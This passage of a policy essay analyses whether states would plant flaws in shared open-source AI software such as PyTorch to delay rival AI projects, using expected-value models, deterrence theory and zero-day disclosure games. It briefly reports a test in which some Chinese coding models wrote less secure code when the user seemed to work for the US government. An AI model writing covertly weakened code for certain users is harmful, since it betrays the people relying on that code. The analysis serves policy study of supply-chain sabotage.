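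If American and Chinese users stopped sharing a library, each side would have fewer people to find bugs in its version and would have to write many of the same improvements itself. How much the attacker suffered would depend on which side it was. If evidence showed that China had tampered with PyTorch, Chinese engineers could lose the trust they need to become maintainers, and their employers might lose influence in the PyTorch Foundation. Evidence of American tampering would make foreign companies doubt the many projects that American organisations host.

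Lohn argued in 2021 that the United States should avoid such a separation. He proposed international talks on which targets should be off limits, and thought they might deter some attacks and would help justify an aggressive response to anyone who broke the agreed limits.

Lohn also wanted the United States to remain the main source of shared data, models and libraries, because it could then trust them more. He argued that it should support its technology companies and their habit of sharing while "refraining from aggressions that would drive rival nations off these sharing platforms". If rivals left, they would build their own sites for distributing code. Once those sites became popular, developers elsewhere might download from them, which would give a hostile government another place to tamper with software. Lohn compared this to computer chips, where the United States had lost confidence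 in its supply when it lost its dominance in manufacturing.

Lohn's argument was partly about pressure to cut rivals off from sites like GitHub, and his evidence concerned sanctions rather than sabotage. The US Treasury had forced GitHub to restrict users in sanctioned countries, and he wrote that China had since tried to establish alternatives such as Gitee and Code.net. His argument reasonably extends to sabotage, because a deliberate flaw would give a country a stronger reason to leave than seeing users blocked in another country. But a saboteur may expect never to be found out, whereas blocked accounts are visible to everyone.

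The argument is also much stronger for the United States than for China. Lohn asked how the United States could keep its existing dominance. If the Chinese government already wanted its own platforms, it might see some benefit in an exposure that pushed Chinese companies towards them, even if it had planted the flaw itself.

### What has pushed developers apart so far

Gitee began in 2013, six years before GitHub restricted accounts in places such as Iran and Crimea. Those restrictions did not cover China, but they showed its officials what American sanctions could later do there. In 2020 China's industry ministry chose a group led by Gitee's operator to build a national code-hosting platform. Sanctions probably sped up an existing industrial policy. GitHub and Gitee may still host the same code, because developers can keep copies of a project on both.

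Sanctions also led to the best-known removal of developers from an open-source project. In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman removed about a dozen people with Russian connections from the Linux kernel's list of maintainers, citing "various compliance requirements". Another kernel developer, James Bottomley, later explained that the project could not list maintainers whose employers were under American sanctions. Nobody accused the removed maintainers of planting bad code, and their earlier work stayed in the kernel. But the kernel lost experienced reviewers, and programmers elsewhere learned that they could lose their positions because of their governments' or employers' actions.

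China's most direct official response to tampered open-source code was a public warning issued by the Ministry of State Security on 18 June 2026, after a burst of attacks on open-source packages and commercial tools. The ministry described how such attacks spread from a single component to everything that depends on it. According to a summary by Wang Li of the state broadcaster CCTV, *软件“供应链投毒”来势汹汹 国家安全部发布安全提醒* (2026), the ministry advised developers to download components from official sites, keep an inventory of them and replace any that were unmaintained or of unclear origin. It blamed no foreign government and did not tell companies to leave foreign projects.

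CISA gave American agencies similar advice six weeks later. Its guidance names xz-utils as an example of the risks, according to Jamison's *CISA Releases Open Source Software Security Guidance for Agencies* (2026). CISA still encouraged agencies to use open-source software and contribute improvements, as Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026) describes. Both governments knew of recent tampering and recommended more checking instead of separation.

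In December, Senator Cotton (2025) asked the national cyber director to track contributions to open-source software from developers in adversary nations. He cited the xz-utils backdoor and noted that Alibaba and Huawei were among the 20 largest contributors.

Cotton also mentioned fast-glob, a tool for finding files whose only maintainer works for the technology company Yandex in Russia. More than 30 Pentagon programmes use it, according to DCOD's *Le code d'origine russe s'infiltre dans des apps sensibles* (2026), but nobody has found malicious code in it. Of the examples in Cotton's letter, only xz-utils contained a known backdoor, and the backdoor author's country is unknown. Tracking contributors by country could give early warning of some risks, but somebody like Jia Tan can invent both a name and a nationality.

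Other restrictions limit access to systems or finished AI models. A December 2025 defence bill barred people in certain countries from the Pentagon's cloud systems, after the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft let foreign engineers work on military systems through American "escorts" (Nextgov, *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters*, 2025). The year's defence legislation also bars the Pentagon from using DeepSeek's AI, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. China has approved no leading American model for public use.

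Some evidence supports suspicion of Chinese models, but it does not prove sabotage. In May 2026 the government contractor Booz Allen Hamilton tested four of them and found that three wrote code with more security flaws when the user seemed to work for the American government. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) reports that the results did not show that the flaws were inserted deliberately. In November, a report from two congressional committees warned companies against building Chinese models into their products, because removing them later could take years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). The same reasoning could persuade a government to replace a foreign library before anyone finds a flaw in it.

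| Move | Main cause | Had somebody found tampering? | What it separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's national code-hosting platform, 2020 | Industrial policy and fear of sanctions | No | Websites, but not necessarily code |
| Removal of Russian Linux maintainers, 2024 | Sanctions | No | People from positions of authority |
| Pentagon cloud restrictions, 2025 | Fear of espionage | No | Foreign staff from military systems |
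| Cotton's request, 2025 | Fear of foreign influence, partly because of xz-utils | Yes, in xz-utils | Nothing yet |
| Chinese warning, June 2026 | Recent attacks on software packages | Yes | Nothing; it recommended checks |
| CISA guidance, July 2026 | Wider effort to secure government software | Yes, in xz-utils | Nothing; it encouraged contributions |

So far, sanctions and industrial policy have separated American, Chinese and Russian developers more than sabotage has. Commercial interests also encourage them to work together. Alibaba Cloud and Cambricon joined the PyTorch Foundation in 2026, two years after the xz-utils backdoor became public and despite years of American export controls.

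These events don't test Lohn's prediction very well, because nobody has publicly caught a government sabotaging a shared AI library. The closest test may be Alibaba's ban on Claude Code, which came within days of hidden code being discovered in it. Alibaba could act quickly because it had its own programming assistant ready. A Chinese laboratory that wanted to leave PyTorch would have to rewrite much of its training code for Huawei's MindSpore or another framework, so it might keep a carefully checked private copy of PyTorch instead. That copy would still contain mostly shared code, but the laboratory's engineers would have less reason to tell anyone abroad what they found in it.

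## Whether shared dependence deters sabotage

Even a Chinese laboratory with its own vetted copy of PyTorch would run mostly the same code as its American rivals, so a government that sabotages that code risks slowing its own side. Political scientists call this mutual dependence "entanglement". It can restrain an attacker even if the victim has no defence and never learns who was responsible. That matters for open-source software because investigators often can't identify who tampered with it.

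Shared dependence has restrained governments before. In 2009 China's military wanted the government to sell part of the country's huge dollar reserves in retaliation for American arms sales to Taiwan. The central bank warned that the sale would be very expensive for China too, and its view prevailed. But China was almost certain to lose money from such a sale, whereas a government that plants a flaw in shared software can hope the flaw won't affect its own laboratories.

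### Weighing the gain against the loss

On average, sabotage pays only if

qD > s·o·L + p·R

The left side is the delay the attacker can expect to cause. On the right, s·o·L is the expected blowback and p·R is the expected loss from exposure. The values below are invented, with every gain and loss measured in months of AI progress.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that the sabotage works | 0.2 |
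| D | Delay to the rival if it works | 6 months |
| s | Chance that the flaw escapes its target | 0.1 |
| o | Overlap, as a share of the attacker's critical software | 0.8 |
| L | Loss at home if the flaw escapes and the overlap is complete | 6 months |
| p | Chance of exposure | 0.5 |
| R | Cost of exposure | Unknown |

The expected gain is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 months, and the expected blowback is 0.1 × 0.8 × 6 = 0.48 months. The difference is a net gain of 0.72 months before accounting for the risk of exposure. Since exposure happens half the time, sabotage is worthwhile only if *R* is below 0.72 ÷ 0.5 = 1.44 months, or about six weeks. If the overlap were only 0.1, the expected blowback would fall to 0.06 months and the limit on *R* would rise to 2.28 months, or about ten weeks.

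The assumed six-month delay favors the saboteur, since software sabotage would more plausibly delay a laboratory by days or weeks. If *D* and *L* were both one month, the limit on *R* would fall from six weeks to about one week. A 20 percent chance of success may also be too high. At the 3.6 percent from the earlier example, the expected gain would be 0.22 months, less than the blowback, so sabotage would be a net loss even if exposure had no consequences. This somewhat overstates the case against sabotage, because a flaw that rarely harmed the rival would rarely harm anyone at home either.

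Overlap matters most when the flaw can't tell one side from the other. Suppose it is as likely to work at home as abroad, so that *s* equals *q*, and would cause the same delay in both places. The expected gain minus the blowback is then

qD(1 − o)

With an overlap of 0.8, the attacker keeps only a fifth of the gain, and with complete overlap it keeps nothing. At the other extreme, where the flaw never escapes its target, overlap doesn't matter. A government's restraint therefore depends on its own estimate of *s*, which may be too low. The programmer who aimed node-ipc at Russia and Belarus presumably didn't expect his protest to reach game developers elsewhere.

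In this example, a government would gain more by hiding the flaw well enough to halve the chance of exposure than by moving nearly all of its laboratories to other software. Cutting that chance from 0.5 to 0.25 would double the limit on *R* to 2.88 months.

The inequality leaves out the cost of the operation. *Disclose or Exploit?*, by Chen, Han and colleagues, models how states use software flaws and includes such a cost. It cites an estimate that creating Stuxnet took ten people at least two to three years. If an operation cost the equivalent of half a month of AI progress, the limit on *R* would fall from 1.44 to 0.44 months. But the money would probably come from an intelligence agency's budget, so any conversion into months is partly arbitrary.

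The inequality leaves out harm to hospitals, banks and allies too, unless the government includes their losses in *L*. It also omits the chance that a third country overtakes both rivals while they repair their software. Finally, it compares averages, and a cautious government might reject sabotage that would benefit it on average if the worst outcome is bad enough.

The values also depend on one another. If sabotage is exposed, people trust the upstream project less, which harms a state more if its own laboratories rely on that project. A state that moves to other software therefore reduces *R* as well as the blowback, so the rise from 1.44 to 2.28 months may understate how much restraint the state loses.

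### What separation would change

Sharing software may deter rivals from sabotaging it, but that doesn't always make sharing the safer choice. A potential target can also protect itself by moving to separate software. If the potential saboteur moves instead, it can damage the shared software with less risk to its own projects.

The worst case for the rival is that the attacker's laboratories stop using PyTorch while its own keep using it. Sabotage through PyTorch would be just as likely to succeed, and the attacker would have less to fear from it because the two sides would share less software.

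If the rival leaves instead, the attacker has to tamper with the rival's new framework. The attacker's own laboratories probably don't use that framework, so the overlap is low again. But the chance of success may also fall, because a foreign newcomer would stand out more in a project that few foreigners use. With an overlap of 0.1, the limit on *R* returns to 1.44 months when *q* is 0.13. So separation would make sabotage less attractive only if it cut the chance of success from 20 percent to below 13 percent.

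A national framework might not achieve that. It would have fewer outside reviewers, and it would still run on Linux and many small libraries from elsewhere. An attacker could instead tamper with one of those libraries, which both countries' projects might still use. Replacing the framework, the most visible shared component, may therefore change less than either government expects.

### States with less to lose

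A month's delay matters more to the leader, which could lose first place, than to a distant laggard, which would be far behind anyway. In the table below, *L* weights each lost month by how much it matters to that state, and the other values are unchanged.

| State | Weighted loss at home | Sabotage pays if exposure costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 12 months | 0.48 months |
| Close rival | 6 months | 1.44 months |
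| Distant laggard | 2 months | 2.08 months |
| State outside the race | 0 | 2.4 months |

The leader has the most to lose and probably the least to gain, because a rival that is behind may not threaten it. It might see more to gain if it feared the rival was about to catch up. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimate that China was about six months behind the United States in 2025. A six-month delay to the American projects would have closed that gap, while a two-week delay would have left most of it.

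Dependence on shared AI software barely restrains a state outside the race, because it has no AI project for a flaw to slow. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate about MAIM, suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI because it can't otherwise compete. Russia is also already under heavy sanctions, so the threat of a few more might not deter it much. The threat of exposure may therefore be weakest against a state that also has little to fear from blowback. Such a state's banks and hospitals still use open-source software, but a flaw that only slowed AI training probably wouldn't affect them.

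A government that wanted nobody to build superintelligence might not see delays to its own AI projects as a loss. MAIM is meant to stop any one state from gaining dominance, and a flaw that slowed every laboratory equally would leave the balance of power roughly where it was. Shared dependence is therefore much less likely to deter such a government than one trying to win the race.

Different parts of a government also have different interests. An intelligence agency might get credit for delaying a rival, while an industry ministry would have to deal with angry companies at home. In the dispute over the dollar holdings, the central bank knew about the plan and could object. If only a few spies knew about a planted flaw, the officials who would understand the harm it could do at home might not get the chance to object.

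### When losing seems worse than getting caught

A government that expects defeat to be permanent may accept almost any cost to avoid it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares a nuclear standoff with a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do every kind of mental work at least as well as people can. In the nuclear case, a state that waits survives. It should strike first only if the prize is worth more than

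V* = (I + (1 − π)W)/π

Here π is the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, *W* is the attacker's loss from nuclear war if it doesn't, and *I* is a loss the attacker suffers either way. Suppose *W* is 100, *I* is 10 and π is one half. The prize must then be worth more than 120 to justify a strike. If *W* were 200, the threshold would be 220. If *W* stayed at 100 but the chance of success fell to 10 percent, it would be 1,000. Destructive weapons that can survive an attack therefore make waiting more attractive.

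In the AGI race that the paper models, waiting isn't safe for the follower. If the leader builds AGI and controls it, the follower is completely dominated, and if the leader loses control, both are ruined. The follower can't threaten the leader with a second strike, so it has much less reason to be patient.

The effect on sabotage can be large. Suppose a government considers defeat as bad as losing 1,000 months of progress, and believes sabotage would reduce the chance of defeat by one percentage point. That adds ten months to the expected gain. With an overlap of 0.8, the limit on *R* would rise from 1.44 to 21.44 months, so a few sanctions or expelled diplomats would hardly matter.

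The same fear of losing the race, however, makes blowback worse, because a flaw that slowed the government's own laboratories would make defeat more likely. Even a desperate state would have to consider whether the flaw would slow its rival more than itself. Exposure could also lead to war, which might be as bad as losing the race. Fear of losing could therefore make a state willing to risk moderate punishment, but not war or a serious setback to its own laboratories.

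Shared dependence may not deter a desperate state. Trade with the United States did not stop Japan from attacking Pearl Harbor. The United States had used Japan's dependence against it by imposing an embargo, and Japanese leaders feared that the embargo would ruin their country if they did nothing.

Not everyone agrees that losing the AI race would be so terrible. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that superintelligence would necessarily bring world domination, because AI may improve gradually, rivals may steal the leading model, and nuclear weapons may still deter an attack. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that very fast AI progress would make it harder for the winner to keep control of its own system.

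Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a small lead could grow quickly once AI systems did all the research needed to build their successors. They expect governments to take that possibility seriously. Fear of it can affect a government's decision even if a small lead would not actually grow that way.

### Can a hidden flaw support a threat?

A state can secretly use sabotage to delay a rival. But for MAIM to deter the rival, the rival must expect sabotage and therefore give up its bid for dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that MAIM works only if the main states already believe in it. If a government blames a sabotaged training run on ordinary bugs, it loses time but doesn't learn what its rival will tolerate.

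Showing the rival a flaw would be convincing, but it would also let the maintainers repair it. *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long's article on secret military capabilities, describes this as a trade-off between political advantage and effectiveness in war. War on the Rocks observes that a tank still works after the enemy has seen it, but some secret capabilities don't. Its example is an alleged American effort to disable North Korean missiles through cyber and electronic attacks. If North Korea understood which weaknesses the United States was using, it could fix them.

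Green and Long find that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability if they can replace it and the adversary might struggle to counter it. A flaw in PyTorch hardly meets the second condition, because the maintainers could publish a fix within days. It might meet the first if the attacker had planted several others, but the discovery of one could lead people to the rest.

The attacker could instead claim to have planted a flaw without saying where. Delaney suggests that even a false claim might stop the United States from trusting its own models for sensitive work. Making the claim would take almost no money or effort, and nobody could easily disprove it. But it would start a search through shared code, including code that the attacker's own laboratories use. If nobody found anything, other governments might treat the next threat as a bluff.

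Timing is another weakness. A government that saw its rival cross a line could hardly respond by starting an operation as slow as the one against xz-utils. It would need a flaw already in place that it could activate on demand and switch off if the rival backed down. Both would be difficult if the training cluster were isolated.

### Attribution and reliability

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, and argue that MAIM lacks some of them and may lack the rest. A country that suffers a nuclear attack, for instance, knows who launched it. Cyberattacks are harder to attribute, and Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to make attribution even harder by imitating other countries' coding styles and methods.

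They also doubt that sabotage would work reliably. Nuclear retaliation would almost certainly devastate its target, but a cyberattack might not stop an AI project, which could rebuild its data centres or train its models elsewhere. The threat of sabotage might not be believable either, because the United States could threaten severe retaliation. They note that its 2018 nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

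Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this comparison with nuclear deterrence misunderstands MAIM. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack, while MAIM relies on the threat of disabling a dangerous project before it is finished. Attribution matters less under MAIM, because the risk of losing its project can deter a state that doesn't know who would sabotage it. Hendrycks and Khoja also defend ambiguity about when a state would act, since nuclear deterrence is ambiguous too. Nobody has tested exactly how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response.

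The reply on attribution is partly convincing, because a laboratory may hesitate over an expensive project if it expects somebody to ruin it. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to escalate step by step, so that each act of sabotage warns the rival to stop. An anonymous bug can't serve as that warning unless somebody admits to planting it, and admitting it would bring back the risk of punishment.

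They answer the doubts about reliability mainly by pointing to other weaknesses, such as huge data centres that are hard to hide, poor security at laboratories and fragile chip supplies. Those weaknesses may make MAIM possible, but they are little help in judging whether a state could sabotage a rival's AI project through a flaw in open-source code.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, where Barnett and Scher work, sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds that MAIM as a whole fails to meet several of them. A hidden flaw in shared code meets some of these conditions less well than other kinds of sabotage do, and meets one better.

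| MIRI's condition | How a hidden flaw in shared code fares |
|---|---|
| The rival can't do the unwanted thing without crossing a red line | The choice of weapon makes no difference |
| The deterring state can monitor the line | The flaw may give no information from an isolated cluster |
| It can communicate the line clearly | It can, but an unexplained bug won't do so |
| It can credibly carry out the threat | Poorly, because proof invites repair |
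| It is credibly willing to do so | Better than for missiles, although high overlap may make the rival doubt it |
| The harm outweighs what the rival would gain | Poorly, if the delay is only days or weeks |
| The rival responds to costs and benefits | Uncertain, especially if it fears losing the race |

MIRI thinks sabotage would probably delay an AI project without stopping it, partly because developers can return to an earlier version of the model. *Refining MAIM* describes two war games in which teams playing the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides slowed down but carried on. Its author had not yet seen a game in which sabotage, or even physical strikes, stopped AI development altogether. A few games are weak evidence about real governments, but they fit what is known about software.

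A threat of delay is also unlikely to persuade a rival to stop. RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that giving up an AI programme is about as bad as losing it to sabotage. When the threat is a software flaw, giving up would usually be worse. In the first example, a rival that kept going could expect to lose 1.2 months, but stopping would end its chance of winning. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still force the rival to spend money on security and might push it towards less risky methods. Those effects are useful but fall well short of making the rival abandon the race.

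Delaney is more optimistic about MAIM in general. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and if that happens, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. This estimate covers everything from cyberattacks to nuclear strikes, so the chance that hidden flaws in open-source code would be enough must be much lower.

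### If AI systems fix the bugs

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a different problem for MAIM. A well-funded AI project might use so many AI systems to find and fix bugs that even a government's best hackers would struggle to harm it. They add that severe, well-aimed cyberattacks have been rare even in wars involving skilled states. If sabotage stopped working, a state could only threaten missile strikes to halt a rival, and bad intelligence might lead it to hit the wrong data centre.

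This defence works less well for code written outside the laboratory. The AI systems would have to check every new release of PyTorch, its dependencies and the operating system, as well as the laboratory's own programs. Transformers alone brings in about 300 other packages. A tool that is good at finding security holes may miss a calculation that is slightly wrong. The laboratory also can't make an outside maintainer's account or build system safer by inspecting its own copy of the code.

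With enough AI programmers, a laboratory could itself rewrite much of the open-source code it uses. This would keep out flaws introduced by outsiders, but it would add new mistakes that no outsider could help find. The laboratory would also share less code with its rivals. The richest laboratories might then become hard to sabotage and largely safe from blowback, while poorer ones kept using the public versions. A government with such laboratories would risk little by sabotaging the public code and could still harm its weaker rivals.

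### Repairing flaws or keeping them secret

Besides refraining from sabotage, rivals who share software can pay its maintainers, review one another's changes and check that each release matches its public source. Restraint is almost impossible to verify, because a government can't prove that it has planted nothing. Joint maintenance, however, leaves a public record, and it protects both sides from criminals and from states outside the race.

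Upkeep makes sabotage less likely to succeed. If it halved *q* in the first example to 0.1, the limit on *R* would fall from 1.44 to 0.24 months, or about a week. Against a state with no overlap, the limit would fall from 2.4 to 1.2 months, so upkeep would help even where shared dependence doesn't. But an offer of help can be a cover for sabotage, as it was with Jia Tan, so each side would have good reason to check the other's contributions.

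Intelligence agencies may still not want every flaw repaired. Schneier on Security's *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?* (2014) explains that whoever finds a flaw can help get it fixed, which protects everyone, or keep it secret and use it to attack. According to *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, the American government has used such flaws offensively since at least the 1990s but had no process for sharing them between agencies until 2010. It now has a review, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials from several agencies weigh whether to disclose a flaw.

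Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, in *Would a ‘Cyber Warrior’ Protect Us?* (2010), modelled this choice as a game between two states that run the same software. A state that finds an accidental flaw can report it, which leads to a repair for both, or keep it for a future attack. Being the only one with a secret flaw is worth 1, and facing a rival that has one costs 1. If nobody reports the flaw, each state also suffers a cost δ (delta) from criminals and other attackers. For two equally skilled states and a δ of 0.2, the model gives the first state these average results:

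| | The rival would report flaws | The rival would keep them secret |
|---|---|---|
| The first state reports flaws | 0 | −0.3 |
| The first state keeps them secret | 0.2 | −0.2 |

Each state does better by keeping flaws secret, whatever its rival does. Both therefore keep them secret and get −0.2 each, although each would get 0 if both reported. A state does worst when only it reports, because its rival may find a flaw that the reporting state never notices.

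When δ rises above one third, one of two equally skilled states starts reporting flaws instead of keeping them secret. If their skills differ, the weaker state tends to report first, because it is less likely to be the only one that knows about a flaw. But the model has no stable outcome in which both states report, except in the extreme case where δ equals 1. Sharing software is therefore not enough to make rivals cooperate, even though each would benefit.

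In Chen and colleagues' model, states also choose how long to keep a flaw secret. A state can exploit the flaw for a while and then disclose it, which protects its own users and improves its reputation. If the rival discloses the flaw first, the state loses that benefit and can no longer exploit the flaw. The more a country depends on the software, the more it gains from disclosure. Shared dependence could therefore shorten the period of secrecy without preventing it. Chen and colleagues tested the model only in simulations, since data on what governments do with secret flaws is hard to get.

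The political scientist Joseph Nye proposed a simpler alternative to a treaty. Dark Reading's *To Stockpile or Not to Stockpile Zero-Days?* quotes his suggestion that the United States could disclose the flaws it finds after a limited period, which would also disarm other countries and criminals. Disclosure disarms them only if they have found the same flaws, and they often won't have, given RAND's rate of about 5.7 percent a year for public discovery. AI could strengthen Nye's case, because rivals who search the same code with similar models will probably find more of the same flaws, and keeping a flaw secret is less useful if a rival will soon find it.

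A laboratory might be tempted to keep an error secret if it only harms training. If the laboratory found a wrong calculation in PyTorch, it could correct its own copy and tell nobody, whereas Moore and colleagues assume that a state can't repair its own systems without helping its rival. For a small error, this would hardly be worth the trouble. If the error wasted 1 percent of a 90-day run, the laboratory would gain about 22 hours on its rival, and its engineers would have to reapply the correction to every later release. The laboratory would have more reason to hide a larger error, but its rival would also be more likely to notice the problem and find the cause.
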